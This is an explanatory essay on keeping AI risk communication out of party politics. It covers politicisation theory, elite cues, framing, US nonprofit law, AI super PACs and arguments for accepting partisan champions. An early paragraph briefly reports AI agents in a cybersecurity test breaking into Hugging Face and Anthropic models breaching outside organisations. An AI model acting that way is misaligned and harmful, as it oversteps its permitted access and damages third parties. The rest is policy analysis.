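# Keeping AI risk communication nonpartisan: discourse monitoring, framing and the record of other politicised issues

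## What it means for an issue to become partisan

AI risk communication means informing the public and its representatives about AI risk. Here, AI risk refers to the risk of severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over AI systems and large-scale misuse of them. Academic researchers communicate this risk through papers, interviews and open letters. Research institutes brief legislators, and campaign groups run petitions and adverts. AI companies also publish warnings about the products they sell. These warnings are hard to assess because the companies know the systems best but also have the most money at stake in how people see them.

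Other writers use related terms more broadly. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* includes privacy violations and biased hiring software under "AI safety", as well as engineered pathogens. A poll or a count of news stories that uses the broad sense may be weak evidence about the narrow one.

Public attention rose in 2026 after AI systems caused security incidents. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

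People who warn about AI risk disagree about whether the subject can stay out of party politics and whether it should. Part of that disagreement is over wording, because "political" can mean several things.

### Politicisation, polarisation and salience

Politicisation is the process by which an issue becomes a visible matter of dispute among political actors. Much of the theory comes from research on the European Union. The political scientist Pieter de Wilde, in a 2011 article, defined it as an increase in the polarisation of opinions, interests or values, and in the extent to which people publicly press them on those who make policy. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, draw on his work for three conditions that they apply to AI:

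1. Opposed positions: political actors hold different views on the issue, and those views are common enough to count.
2. Intensity of coverage: the media report on the issue often enough to make it visible.
3. Public resonance: ordinary people regard the issue as relevant.

Kriesi, another scholar of European politics, reports a consensus on a slightly different list. It includes visibility and polarisation, but instead of resonance it has "actor expansion", meaning that a wider range of people and organisations joins the argument. Actor expansion can happen without resonance. For example, trade unions, churches and technology lobbyists might all start fighting over AI while most voters stay indifferent. Kriesi calls an issue fully politicised only when it meets all three conditions, so an issue can be partly politicised.

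Allaham and colleagues consider the coverage condition met for AI, because several earlier studies found a sharp increase in news about the technology. Opposed positions are harder to judge. Allaham and colleagues point out that people can take opposed positions by choosing to talk about different risks, without anyone denying that risks exist. In their sample of US articles from 2022 to 2024, right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to misuse by malicious actors, and left-leaning outlets to socioeconomic and environmental harm.

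Politicisation can also recede. Research on European integration found "a patchwork of politicizing moments" (quoted in Kriesi) rather than a steady increase. A burst of argument after an AI incident may also die down.

Partisan polarisation, a narrower concept than politicisation, is a gap between the positions of supporters or politicians of opposing parties. An issue can be thoroughly politicised without such a gap if, for example, the dispute is between companies and regulators or divides both parties internally. Salience, which is distinct from both, is how much attention an issue gets and how much it influences people's political choices.

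To see how much these can differ, suppose two polls each ask Americans whether the government should require safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI model, and then which three issues will most affect their vote.

| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap | All voters who put AI in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll A | 74% | 71% | 3 points | 38% |
| Poll B | 78% | 41% | 37 points | 2% |

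In Poll A the issue is prominent and there is almost no party gap. Political scientists call something close to this a valence issue, where voters agree on the goal and judge the parties on who seems more likely to deliver it. In Poll B the gap is wide but hardly anyone cares, so a politician could ignore the issue, or cross party lines on it, without losing much support. That could change quickly if the 2% rose to 20%. Someone who tracked only the volume of news would probably miss the split in Poll B, and someone who tracked only the party gap would not see that the issue in Poll A is prominent.

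### How people come to take a side

Few people have time to learn how engineers train or test a large AI model. Most people start with little knowledge and no firm view on technical questions like this, but they can easily form one by looking at what a politician they already trust seems to think. An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that shows supporters which side their party takes.

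US Vice President JD Vance gave a party cue at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the German Marshall Fund, he said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." A Republican who had never thought about AI testing could conclude from this that worrying about safety is something the other side does. It is less clear that many did, because a cue can only influence people who hear it, and not many voters follow speeches at foreign summits.

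In the standard account, by the political scientist John Zaller, people accept a message only if they receive it and find it compatible with the values they already hold. According to *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016), this means that support for a policy rises among well-informed people when political leaders agree on it, and that people tend to follow the leaders who share their political leanings when leaders divide. The public may therefore split over a question without having learned anything new about it.

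Guisinger and Saunders tested when this holds in nine survey experiments on international questions, including the rise of China, climate change and the use of military force. Respondents read a basic description of the issue, and some then read a view widely held among experts, endorsed by an expert with no stated party, a Republican expert or a Democratic expert. The effect depended on how many people did not yet share the expert view and how far the parties' supporters already differed. Where many people had yet to adopt the view and the party gap was small, every version of the message moved opinion, even when the expert came from the other party. Where a gap already existed, respondents resisted the expert without a party label, and only partisan endorsements shifted them, which increased polarisation.

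If AI risk works like this, independent scientists can move opinion in both parties before a split but have much less influence after one, which would be a strong reason to care about timing. However, the researchers could randomly assign only the endorser, not the issue's history. China's rise and climate change differ in many ways besides the size of the party gap, and any of those differences might explain part of the result.

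Researchers also disagree about how much people copy their leaders. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) ran two experiments to test whether citizens follow their party so closely that they ignore other information about a policy. Guisinger and Saunders class his results as mixed and cite them among the evidence that a policy's content matters as well as the party label.

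Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* sets out a different objection from the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff. They argue that the public may lack information but still has principles, and that people take cues from whoever they trust. With trust in government very low, that need not be a party leader. On this view, a nurse's opinion of AI might depend more on the other nurses on her ward than on any senator, and a communicator who monitored only politicians would miss that influence.

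### Frames, messengers and bundles

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. The German Marshall Fund, for example, advises European officials seeking cooperation with the United States to stop calling their work "AI safety" and call it action on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy. The work itself could stay the same. The Fund bases this advice on its reading of recent US policy and gives no experimental evidence that changing the label works.

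A messenger is the person or organisation an audience hears a claim from. In 2025 First Lady Melania Trump backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. A Republican voter might well listen to her on the harms of AI-made images and ignore a professor of technology ethics who made the same point.

Issue bundling means tying one issue to others on which the parties already disagree. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for technical standards, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The German Marshall Fund describes "AI safety" as increasingly contentious since that year, along with AI topics related to diversity, equity and inclusion.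 The instruction grouped AI safety with those topics. A voter who already has a view on diversity programmes can then form a view on testing AI models without hearing an argument about AI.

### Nonpartisan and bipartisan

A bipartisan effort involves people from both main US parties, who may support it for different reasons and describe it in different terms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was bipartisan because it had Senate sponsors from both parties. A nonpartisan effort takes no party's side. A laboratory that publishes its test results for anyone to read is nonpartisan, even if only one party's legislators use them.

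An issue can have few bipartisan bills without dividing the parties, because each party may be proposing its own. The German Marshall Fund tallied nine state bills on transparency by AI developers. Only one had sponsors from both parties, but Democrats proposed four of the others and Republicans proposed the other four.

In US charity law, "nonpartisan" has a more specific meaning. Many research institutes and advocacy groups are tax-exempt charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and donors can deduct what they give. In return, the law absolutely forbids these charities to take part, directly or indirectly, in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office, as the IRS, the federal tax authority, explains in *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. A charity that breaks the rule can lose its exemption and may owe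 tax on the money it spent on the campaign.

*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a guide written for Congress, explains what this means in practice. A charity may not endorse or oppose a candidate, give or lend to a campaign, or hand out campaign literature. It may register voters, host debates and publish voter guides, as long as it shows no preference. Rating the candidates can count as bias even if the criteria are nonpartisan, and so can publishing a guide that covers only the issues the charity cares about. A voter guide on AI alone would therefore be risky. The charity's staff may campaign in their own time, without its support.

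Charities can take positions on policy and do some lobbying, which the IRS defines as trying to influence legislation. Educational work on public policy does not count as lobbying. Charities can choose to follow fixed limits on lobbying spending: 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. Chung notes that very few charities choose these limits. The rest must follow a vaguer rule that lobbying be "no substantial part" of what they do. A group that wants to do more can organise under section 501(c)(4), which allows unlimited lobbying and also campaign work, as long as campaigning is not its main activity. Donors to such a group generally cannot deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

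A charity can support a bill that every Republican opposes and remain legally nonpartisan, but its legal risk rises if the bill becomes an election issue. When the IRS assesses whether a message about an issue has turned into campaigning, it looks for signs such as a named candidate, a date close to an election, and a topic that candidates have used to distinguish themselves from each other. An advert on AI testing that raises no legal question this year could raise one, with the same wording, in a year when two Senate candidates are fighting over AI.

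The campaign ban is being challenged in court. Two Texas churches and other religious groups sued the IRS over it in 2024, and the two sides later agreed a deal that would have let churches endorse candidates. KETR's *Texas judge rejects push to let churches make political endorsements* (2026) reported that a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2026. The Justice Department has since told the appeals court that it largely agrees with the religious groups, according to Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026), and the court had not ruled by mid-October. The deal covered only houses of worship, so an AI charity would not benefit from it directly. Enforcement has long been lax. Journalists found at least 20 violations by churches over two years, more than the IRS had investigated in the previous decade. But organisations also have reasons other than the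 law to stay out of campaigns. Pathway's *Regardless of legal indecision, few pastors want to endorse candidates in services* (2026) reported a survey taken after the IRS announced that churches could endorse candidates, in which 93% of US Protestant pastors said they had no plans to do so during a service.

### Five disputed questions

The argument over party politics and AI risk depends largely on five questions of fact. Most of the evidence on them comes from the United States, where two parties dominate, and it may not apply to countries with more parties or weaker party loyalties.

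1. Is AI risk already a partisan issue, among voters or among politicians?
2. What made other technical issues partisan, climate change above all, and why did some escape?
3. Can careful wording and a good choice of messengers prevent a partisan split?
4. Can discourse monitoring, the repeated and largely automated measurement of what people say about an issue in news, speeches, advertising and social media, give warning early enough to be useful?
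5. Does partisan conflict help or hinder the passage of laws?

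## The case for keeping AI risk out of party politics

The main argument for keeping AI risk out of party politics is that protections would last longer. If opposition to safety measures becomes part of one party's identity, any measures the other party passes will last only until it loses power. This has already happened on a small scale in the United States, where President Donald Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

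An executive order is the easiest protection to undo, because a new president can revoke it without anyone's consent. A statute would last longer, although a hostile administration could enforce it weakly, but a party can rarely pass one alone. Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026 by a wide margin and will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that a bill still needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats therefore need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto.

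A gap in AI rules could also do more damage than a gap in most policies, because a company might train a dangerous model during it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without rules and 0.1% under a strict law. Over 20 years, the total chance is about 2% if the strict law stays in force throughout, but about 10.5% if it applies only in the ten years when the party that passed it governs. A weaker law that both parties keep would be safer than the lapsing strict law if it cut the yearly chance to 0.3%, for a total of about 6%. If it cut the yearly chance only to 0.8%, the total would be about 15%, and the strict law would be the better choice even though it lapses half the time.

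How bad a partisan split would be depends on how much regulation is necessary. Even a party that opposed AI safety in general would probably accept some measures. Supporters of both parties, for example, widely agree that people under domestic violence restraining orders should not have guns. Someone who thinks basic testing and incident reports would be enough has less to fear from polarisation than someone who thinks survival requires strict limits on training.

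### Quiet policy and sudden change

Some advocates explain the danger with punctuated equilibrium, a model that the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. In this model, policy on an issue changes little for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. During the quiet periods, a small "subsystem" of agencies, congressional committees and interest groups runs the issue, describing it in technical terms and adjusting the rules gradually. Then a disaster or scandal, a new moral story in the media or a social movement draws in party leaders and the wider public, and politicians make large changes that they justify by ideology.

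Advocates use gun control as their example. Before the 1980s, policymakers and experts mostly treated it as a matter of crime prevention and public safety. The turning point was the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention in Cincinnati, where the group shifted its focus from hunting, conservation and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Gun control then became a fight over party and identity, and the laws became more extreme. Some states now let people carry a gun without a permit, while others have red-flag laws, which let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous.

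Advocates fear that AI rules would swing as gun laws have and that a hostile government would severely weaken them. But gun laws became looser in some states and stricter in others, which is better evidence of instability than of a general defeat for safety. Instability would still be a serious problem for AI, since a model trained under lenient rules can do harm anywhere.

AI is also probably no longer an issue for specialists alone. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI with Trump, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In November voters in 10 states decided ballot questions about data centres. But an issue can spread beyond specialists without dividing the parties. Advocates of a nonpartisan approach disagree about whether to keep AI risk as quiet as possible or make it prominent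 in both parties at once.

### Keeping the issue technical

Advocates of keeping AI risk out of party politics want to treat it as a technical problem and describe it in plain language that appeals to universal concerns, such as the welfare of future generations. They cite the ozone treaty as a case where moral and technical descriptions supported each other. They also want standard tests of AI models, of the kind METR runs, so that legislators in both parties can argue from the same numbers. Under their proposals, AI companies would report failures to a confidential database like the one US aviation uses for safety reports. Research institutes would brief both parties every year and give journalists of different political leanings early access to their results. Experts, sometimes together with ordinary citizens, would meet to work out standards before the parties took positions.

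If AI risk were kept out of party politics, each party would find it harder to tell its own version of the facts. Guisinger and Saunders offer some support for this, finding that experts without a party label can change opinion while the party gap is small. The evidence for the particular measures is weaker. It consists mostly of past issues that advocates chose because they turned out well, and those issues may have stayed nonpartisan for other reasons.

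In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone, a policy adviser at a British think tank on extreme risks, recommends policies that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal the government already has. A government that cares about growth might fund AI-assisted vaccine research, which would also help against engineered pathogens. One that worries about national security might pay for a team that can test advanced models, or prepare for AI-driven cyberattacks on power and water systems. Meanwhile, advocates would draft stricter rules and keep them ready for when interest rises, perhaps after an incident.

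Some people would go further and delay public attention, because they believe Congress passes modest bipartisan bills most easily when few voters are watching. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the AI safety field's history of avoiding public attention. It describes years of private discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach, and says these groups saw little reason to explain advanced AI to people who would never draft a policy.

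The quieter approach also involves keeping a distance from existing cultural disputes, above all from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased software. Because AI ethics has a left-wing reputation, the advice is for safety advocates to stay neutral towards it, without joining the movement, attacking it or competing with it for attention.

### Building support in both parties

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns openly for AI safeguards. It is led by two former members of Congress, the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and the Utah Republican Chris Stewart. Its network includes super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics, lists Carson as the head of Jobs and Democracy PAC, which focuses on Democrats, and Stewart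 as the head of Defending Our Values, which focuses on Republicans. A third committee, Public First PAC, is bipartisan.

This structure lets candidates from either party take support from a committee run by a member of their own party. Public First planned to ask candidates about transparency, child protection, jobs, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state rules, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Its first adverts supported two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts. By December 2026, however, the Democratic committee had spent $18.49 million on campaigning, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), while its Republican counterpart had spent $7.88 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

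*Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, danieleth's commentary on the group's launch, gives the reasoning behind its prominence. Polls show that voters in both parties want more AI regulation, but politicians can ignore them while they vote on other issues and the industry offers money. When large donors fund both sides of the fight over regulation, the fight draws attention to AI, so more people vote on the issue and politicians have more reason to follow voters than donors. Carson made a similar claim in June, saying that the political risk now lay in "ignoring the public demand for safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

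This works only as long as voters in both parties stay on the same side. Attention also leads politicians to take public positions, and if a party's leaders oppose safeguards, some of its voters may follow. So the strategy needs well-known people in each party who are already committed to safeguards. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have been pressing for a vote on their joint AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Outside Congress, lironshapira, in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, interviewed Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, two Republican campaigners who are trying to bring parents and faith leaders into the cause. Brendan Steinhauser helped build the Tea Party, the conservative movement against taxes and government spending, so conservatives may trust him more than they would a computer scientist.

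### The argument against a second cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay, discusses what AI safety advocates say about other subjects. It describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies to Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. People start to wonder whether the threat is real, since she gives zoning so much attention, and they come to see the asteroid as one more political cause.

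The essay considers it impossible for AI safety to stay out of politics, because the movement wants to regulate some of the world's richest companies and sign treaties with rival states. It separates "load-bearing" politics, meaning whatever the goal requires, from "hobby" politics, such as an AI researcher's opinions on immigration or the Middle East. Each hobby opinion puts off some people who would otherwise have listened, and this hurts everyone in the movement because the public sees them as one group.

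The essay proposes three rules. Safety organisations should take no position on other subjects and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety, though charities under section 501(c)(3) can't use that exception. The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves. The movement should look for champions on both the left and the right.

One reader objected that the software activist Richard Stallman posts about dozens of subjects, yet nobody could doubt that he takes climate change seriously. The essay's author replied that some people are less annoying than others, but that every unrelated opinion still drives listeners away for no real benefit. That seems likely, but the essay doesn't measure how many listeners leave.

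It is harder to say which causes are unrelated. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) presents regulating AI as one more round in the long struggle of unions and the populist left with big companies. On that view, opposition to monopolies is essential to the campaign. The essay's rule can't settle this, because people who disagree about where AI risk comes from will also disagree about what they need to campaign on.

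An AI risk movement that tied itself to opposition to data centres could win nearly every local vote and still do little about catastrophic risk. In November 2026 voters supported restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 local votes with complete counts. These campaigns were mostly about the environment, noise and electricity bills, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. Companies can build in another state or country instead, and engineers can improve models without more computing power. Gage writes in *The AI Factions* that even some left-wing AI populists consider data centres the wrong fight to attach to AI regulation.

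### The false opposition between ethics and safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study harms that AI already causes objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers.

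Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which first appeared that year as *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, warn against treating the AI debate as a war between two camps. According to the stereotypes, the ethics camp cares only about present social harms such as discrimination, and the safety camp only about human extinction. Safety researchers do generally expect AI agents that people can't control if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. But both want strong regulation, often through the same policies, and both believe technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously.

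The political danger is what the paper calls sorting, in which opinions on many separate questions merge into two sets. People then find it easier to stereotype the other side. They also lose "surprising validators", people who openly say that their usual opponents have a point, such as an ethics researcher who defends work on loss of control. In 2023 both the left and the right were divided over whether to take loss of control seriously. Bristow and colleagues took that as a sign that the quarrel wasn't yet fully partisan. They feared deadlock over regulation if each party adopted one camp. Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets differed in emphasis, which suggests that the parties could divide this way.

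The paper's recommendations include joint open letters, dividing the harms among government departments, and experiments to settle disputed claims where possible. It also reports that some ethics researchers want an admission in return that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by making their products sound powerful, whether or not the risk is real. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a forum post, reports signs that the two groups are moving closer. But they still use some words differently. According to Gage's guide, "safety" means extinction risk to one group and bias and discrimination to the other.

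### Where the advice conflicts

Suppose a Democratic state legislator asks an AI safety institute to support a bill with two parts. One requires outside tests of large AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the other requires audits of hiring software for racial bias.

An adviser who wants to keep the issue technical would help design the tests and stay away from the audits. The second-cause essay would probably support the same advice, but because hiring bias isn't the main danger. Bristow and colleagues would see an opportunity, because a safety institute would be a surprising validator for the audits. Someone building support in both parties would look for a Republican co-sponsor, who might want to replace the audits with rules on children's use of chatbots, which are also a second cause but one that more Republicans like.

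The institute could avoid some of this difficulty by asking for two separate bills. It could then campaign for the tests while still saying publicly that the audits are worthwhile, which would fit the advice to stay neutral towards AI ethics rather than attack it.

Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Nobody can both delay public attention to AI and buy television adverts about it, or both use the same message for everyone and tailor it to each party. Different organisations could specialise, with charities doing quiet research and groups like Public First running campaigns, and US tax law already pushes them that way. But if the second-cause essay is right that the public sees a single movement, a partisan advert from one group will damage the quiet work of another.

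### Testing the case

Universal language does not always keep an issue out of party politics. Climate campaigners talked about saving the planet for everyone's children, but the issue still divided Americans by party. The second-cause essay blames this partly on industries that stood to lose money from carbon taxes and drilling restrictions, and that spent decades presenting climate action as a left-wing project. The proposed solutions also resembled policies the left already wanted, and activists added other causes of their own. The essay finds the same weakness in AI, where "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing and "beat China" sounds right-wing. AI safety also has a well-funded opponent in Leading the Future, a $140 million super PAC network that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president helped to fund.

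The essay concludes that agreement between the parties is unstable, and that keeping it takes constant work and separate reasons for each side to care. That is a reasonable defence of Public First's approach, but it gives up much of the hope behind the technical approach. One reader usefully questioned the climate comparison by pointing out that prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly split on climate action, so the American pattern may not apply elsewhere.

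AI companies are also more divided than the fossil-fuel lobby in the essay's account. Anthropic has given Public First $40 million, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). This helps balance the spending but also gives opponents an easy line of attack. Citation Needed notes that critics already suggest Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business.

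Another objection is that if safety advocates stay quiet, politicians will define the issue for them, as some already are. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Trump wrote that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, has told his party's leaders that the next two years are an "audition" in which Democrats can show voters that they deliver on AI safety. Silence may also leave advocates badly informed. The post *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long worked on AI risk, neglect research that depends on politics and understand the US government poorly because they avoid partisan subjects in public.

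The best reply is that quiet policy work can continue while AI risk is debated in public. Wiblin thinks some narrow measures, such as stopping China from stealing AI models, could win 70 or more Senate votes. He is less sure about protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Bills like these need careful drafting more than publicity. But working on them doesn't answer Trump or Hickenlooper, so silence looks like a poor strategy for the movement as a whole, even if it suits some of its members.

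Separate messages for each party can also look insincere. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* describes adverts from AI-funded super PACs in the 2026 congressional races. One for a Utah Republican quoted Trump's praise of her, and one for an Oregon Democrat said she stood up to drug companies. The adverts were so generic that few viewers could have guessed who paid for them. In the race for governor of Florida, Leading the Future and Public First both supported the Republican Byron Donalds, although the two networks want opposite things from AI policy. Public First's adverts did mention his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws.

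Supporters can reply that members of most coalitions support the same policy for different reasons. A conservative who worries about family life and a liberal who worries about inequality can both sincerely want AI models tested. Whittlestone objects to false pretences, so the policy has to serve the goal its advocates claim for it. A campaign group can check itself by asking whether it wants the same law from both parties, and whether it would mind if each audience saw the other's adverts. Public First's questions to candidates would help it pass this check, because they are about AI policy. Adverts that never mention AI don't build support for the policy, though they don't deceive anyone about it.

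The whole case also assumes that if one party embraced AI safety, the other would turn against it. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) doubts this for an issue as popular as regulating AI companies, and expects a politician who takes it up to gain support without making the issue look worse.

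## The case for accepting partisan champions

In a short essay of 30 November 2026, Garrison Lovely doubts that a popular cause suffers when a partisan takes it up. He is a freelance journalist who has written cover stories for the left-wing magazines *The Nation* and *Jacobin*, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. If Lovely is right, AI safety advocates should welcome champions from either party.

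Lovely agrees that it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety. He limits his claim to issues as prominent and popular as AI safety now is, "or at least regulating AI companies aggressively". The last qualification matters because a voter can want strict rules for AI companies because of electricity bills or children's chatbots, yet have no opinion on loss of control.

Lovely's main target is Trump, who he thinks may be the only person whose agreement is both necessary and sufficient for a freeze on developing the most advanced AI. He expects Trump to agree only if the issue becomes far more prominent. That takes people with big audiences, and many of the biggest audiences are partisan. He favours funding right-wing groups for the same reason. He doubts they would refuse money from a donor who also funds the left, since companies often give to both parties, though they might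 if the donor were as famous for their politics as George Soros or Charles Koch.

### Why the weaker side wants an audience

The theory behind this view is older than the AI debate. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to American political scientists, argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on who takes part. If Harry joins a quarrel between Tom and Dick, the balance changes whatever Harry does. People who expect to win therefore try to keep a conflict private, and people who are losing appeal to the public authorities. A summary of his later book, adambrown.info's *schattschneider the semisovereign people*, gives the example of a street fight where the likely loser shouts something to bring the crowd in on his side.

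Schattschneider observed that bankers, druggists and government contractors watch the government closely because its policies directly affect their businesses, while most people see it from a distance. AI companies are in a similar position to the bankers. If Congress settles a rule on AI testing in quiet meetings, the companies will have lawyers there and the public won't. Advocates who expect to lose in those meetings have a reason to involve voters, and parties are the largest organisations for mobilising them.

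However, a bigger crowd can also join the other side, so Lovely's argument depends on the cause being popular. Schattschneider himself thought that intense conflicts displace weaker ones, and that the greatest danger to any cause is a bigger, unrelated fight that takes over the public's attention and loyalty. An argument about AI testing could become a minor part of the argument about Trump. Schattschneider also said his whole account was a way of looking at politics that nobody could prove.

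A party that championed AI risk could benefit from "owning" the issue, which means that voters think it handles the issue better than its rivals do. Americans tend to favour Democrats on the environment, healthcare and poverty, and Republicans on crime, defence and terrorism, according to *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era*. Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996) compared news reports, the problems voters named as important, and votes in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates stressed different problems, and voters' concerns helped to predict how they voted even after accounting for the standard predictors. A party that voters trust on AI would therefore gain whenever voters worried more about it. That would give the party its own reasons to keep AI in the news, so advocates would need to do much less advertising.

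But issue ownership also creates a difficulty for Lovely's argument, because Petrocik expects candidates to emphasise the issues on which voters favour them. If Democrats came to own AI safety, Republicans might respond by talking about crime, whereas Lovely's argument depends on them giving way on AI.

### Tariffs, Minneapolis and the border

Lovely's first two examples are Trump's big second-term retreats, on tariffs and on what Lovely calls the "occupation" of Minneapolis by immigration agents. Both policies were unpopular and drew intense partisan criticism, which Lovely says hurt Trump and helped his opponents.

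Polls on the economy fit this account. In September 2025 respondents preferred Republicans on the economy by 34% to 24%, according to Particle.news' *Republicans Lead Democrats on Most Key Issues in New Reuters/Ipsos Poll*. About a year later Democrats led by 37% to 28%, according to Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026). Tariffs are only one of many possible causes of this shift, though. Trump may also have been listening to investors more than to Democrats when he paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025, after share and bond prices fell sharply. Investors would probably push him to oppose a freeze in AI development. Lovely concedes that it will be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market.

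Minneapolis is a better example. In a February 2026 poll, 60% of Americans, including nine in ten Democrats but only a fifth of Republicans, thought immigration agents had gone too far, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026). If Lovely is right about why Trump retreated, partisan pressure changed a policy that most of his own supporters still accepted. This makes polarisation seem less harmful but no less likely, since a gap of about 70 points between the parties is what nonpartisan advocates fear. Events may also have mattered more than criticism, because the clashes involving agents had included the fatal shootings of two US citizens.

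The same poll shows why Lovely limits his claim to popular positions. Support for abolishing Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, rose from 44% in 2018 to 63% among Democrats but stayed at about a third among independents. A demand can therefore gain support within a party without gaining any outside it, so advocates of an AI freeze can't assume that a champion would make it popular.

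In the border example, President Biden's handling of immigration was unpopular. Lovely points out that Republican attacks didn't make Biden want a looser border, and that even Abdul El-Sayed, a left-wing Democrat who ran for the Senate in Michigan, has criticised Biden's policy. This is good evidence that a party doesn't automatically do the opposite of what its opponents demand. But the two parties' voters didn't converge. In the February poll, 63% of Democrats opposed deporting unauthorised immigrants, compared with 7% of Republicans. The issue also helped Trump win the 2024 election, so much of the change in policy came from replacing the president. If a change in AI policy depended on the same route, it would have to wait until January 2029.

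### The surveillance cameras

Lovely's last example is the most useful, because the parties had not already taken fixed sides. Flock Safety sells AI-powered cameras that read licence plates and let police search for where a car has been. Its network has about 120,000 cameras, according to Axios' *Flock camera backlash adds fuel to midterm anti-AI frenzy* (2026). When Senator Bernie Sanders publicly opposed the cameras, Lovely writes, many right-wingers shared his post with comments like "Bernie sucks, but this is based" ("based" is slang for admirable).

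People who share a post to praise it are hardly a fair sample of Republicans, so the actions of Republican politicians are better evidence. Sanders spoke out in August 2026. Around the end of that month, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas froze state spending on the cameras and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida announced plans to revoke permits for plate readers on state highways, according to WYSO's *Flock cameras draw opposition from across the political spectrum* (2026). Pennsylvania's candidates for governor said they supported a ban, according to PBS News' *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target as voters balk* (2026). In Michigan, El-Sayed was using the cameras to attack his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, but neither this nor Sanders's criticism deterred Abbott or DeSantis.

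But Sanders joined a backlash already under way in both parties. The Republican senator Josh Hawley had begun an investigation by the time Sanders promised a bill, and more than 100 cities and towns had dropped contracts for plate readers since the start of 2025, according to Truthout's *Sanders Vows to Introduce Legislation to Stop Flock's "AI Mass Surveillance"*. The case shows that a divisive politician can join a cross-party cause without splitting it along party lines, but it is much weaker evidence on whether he could safely start one.

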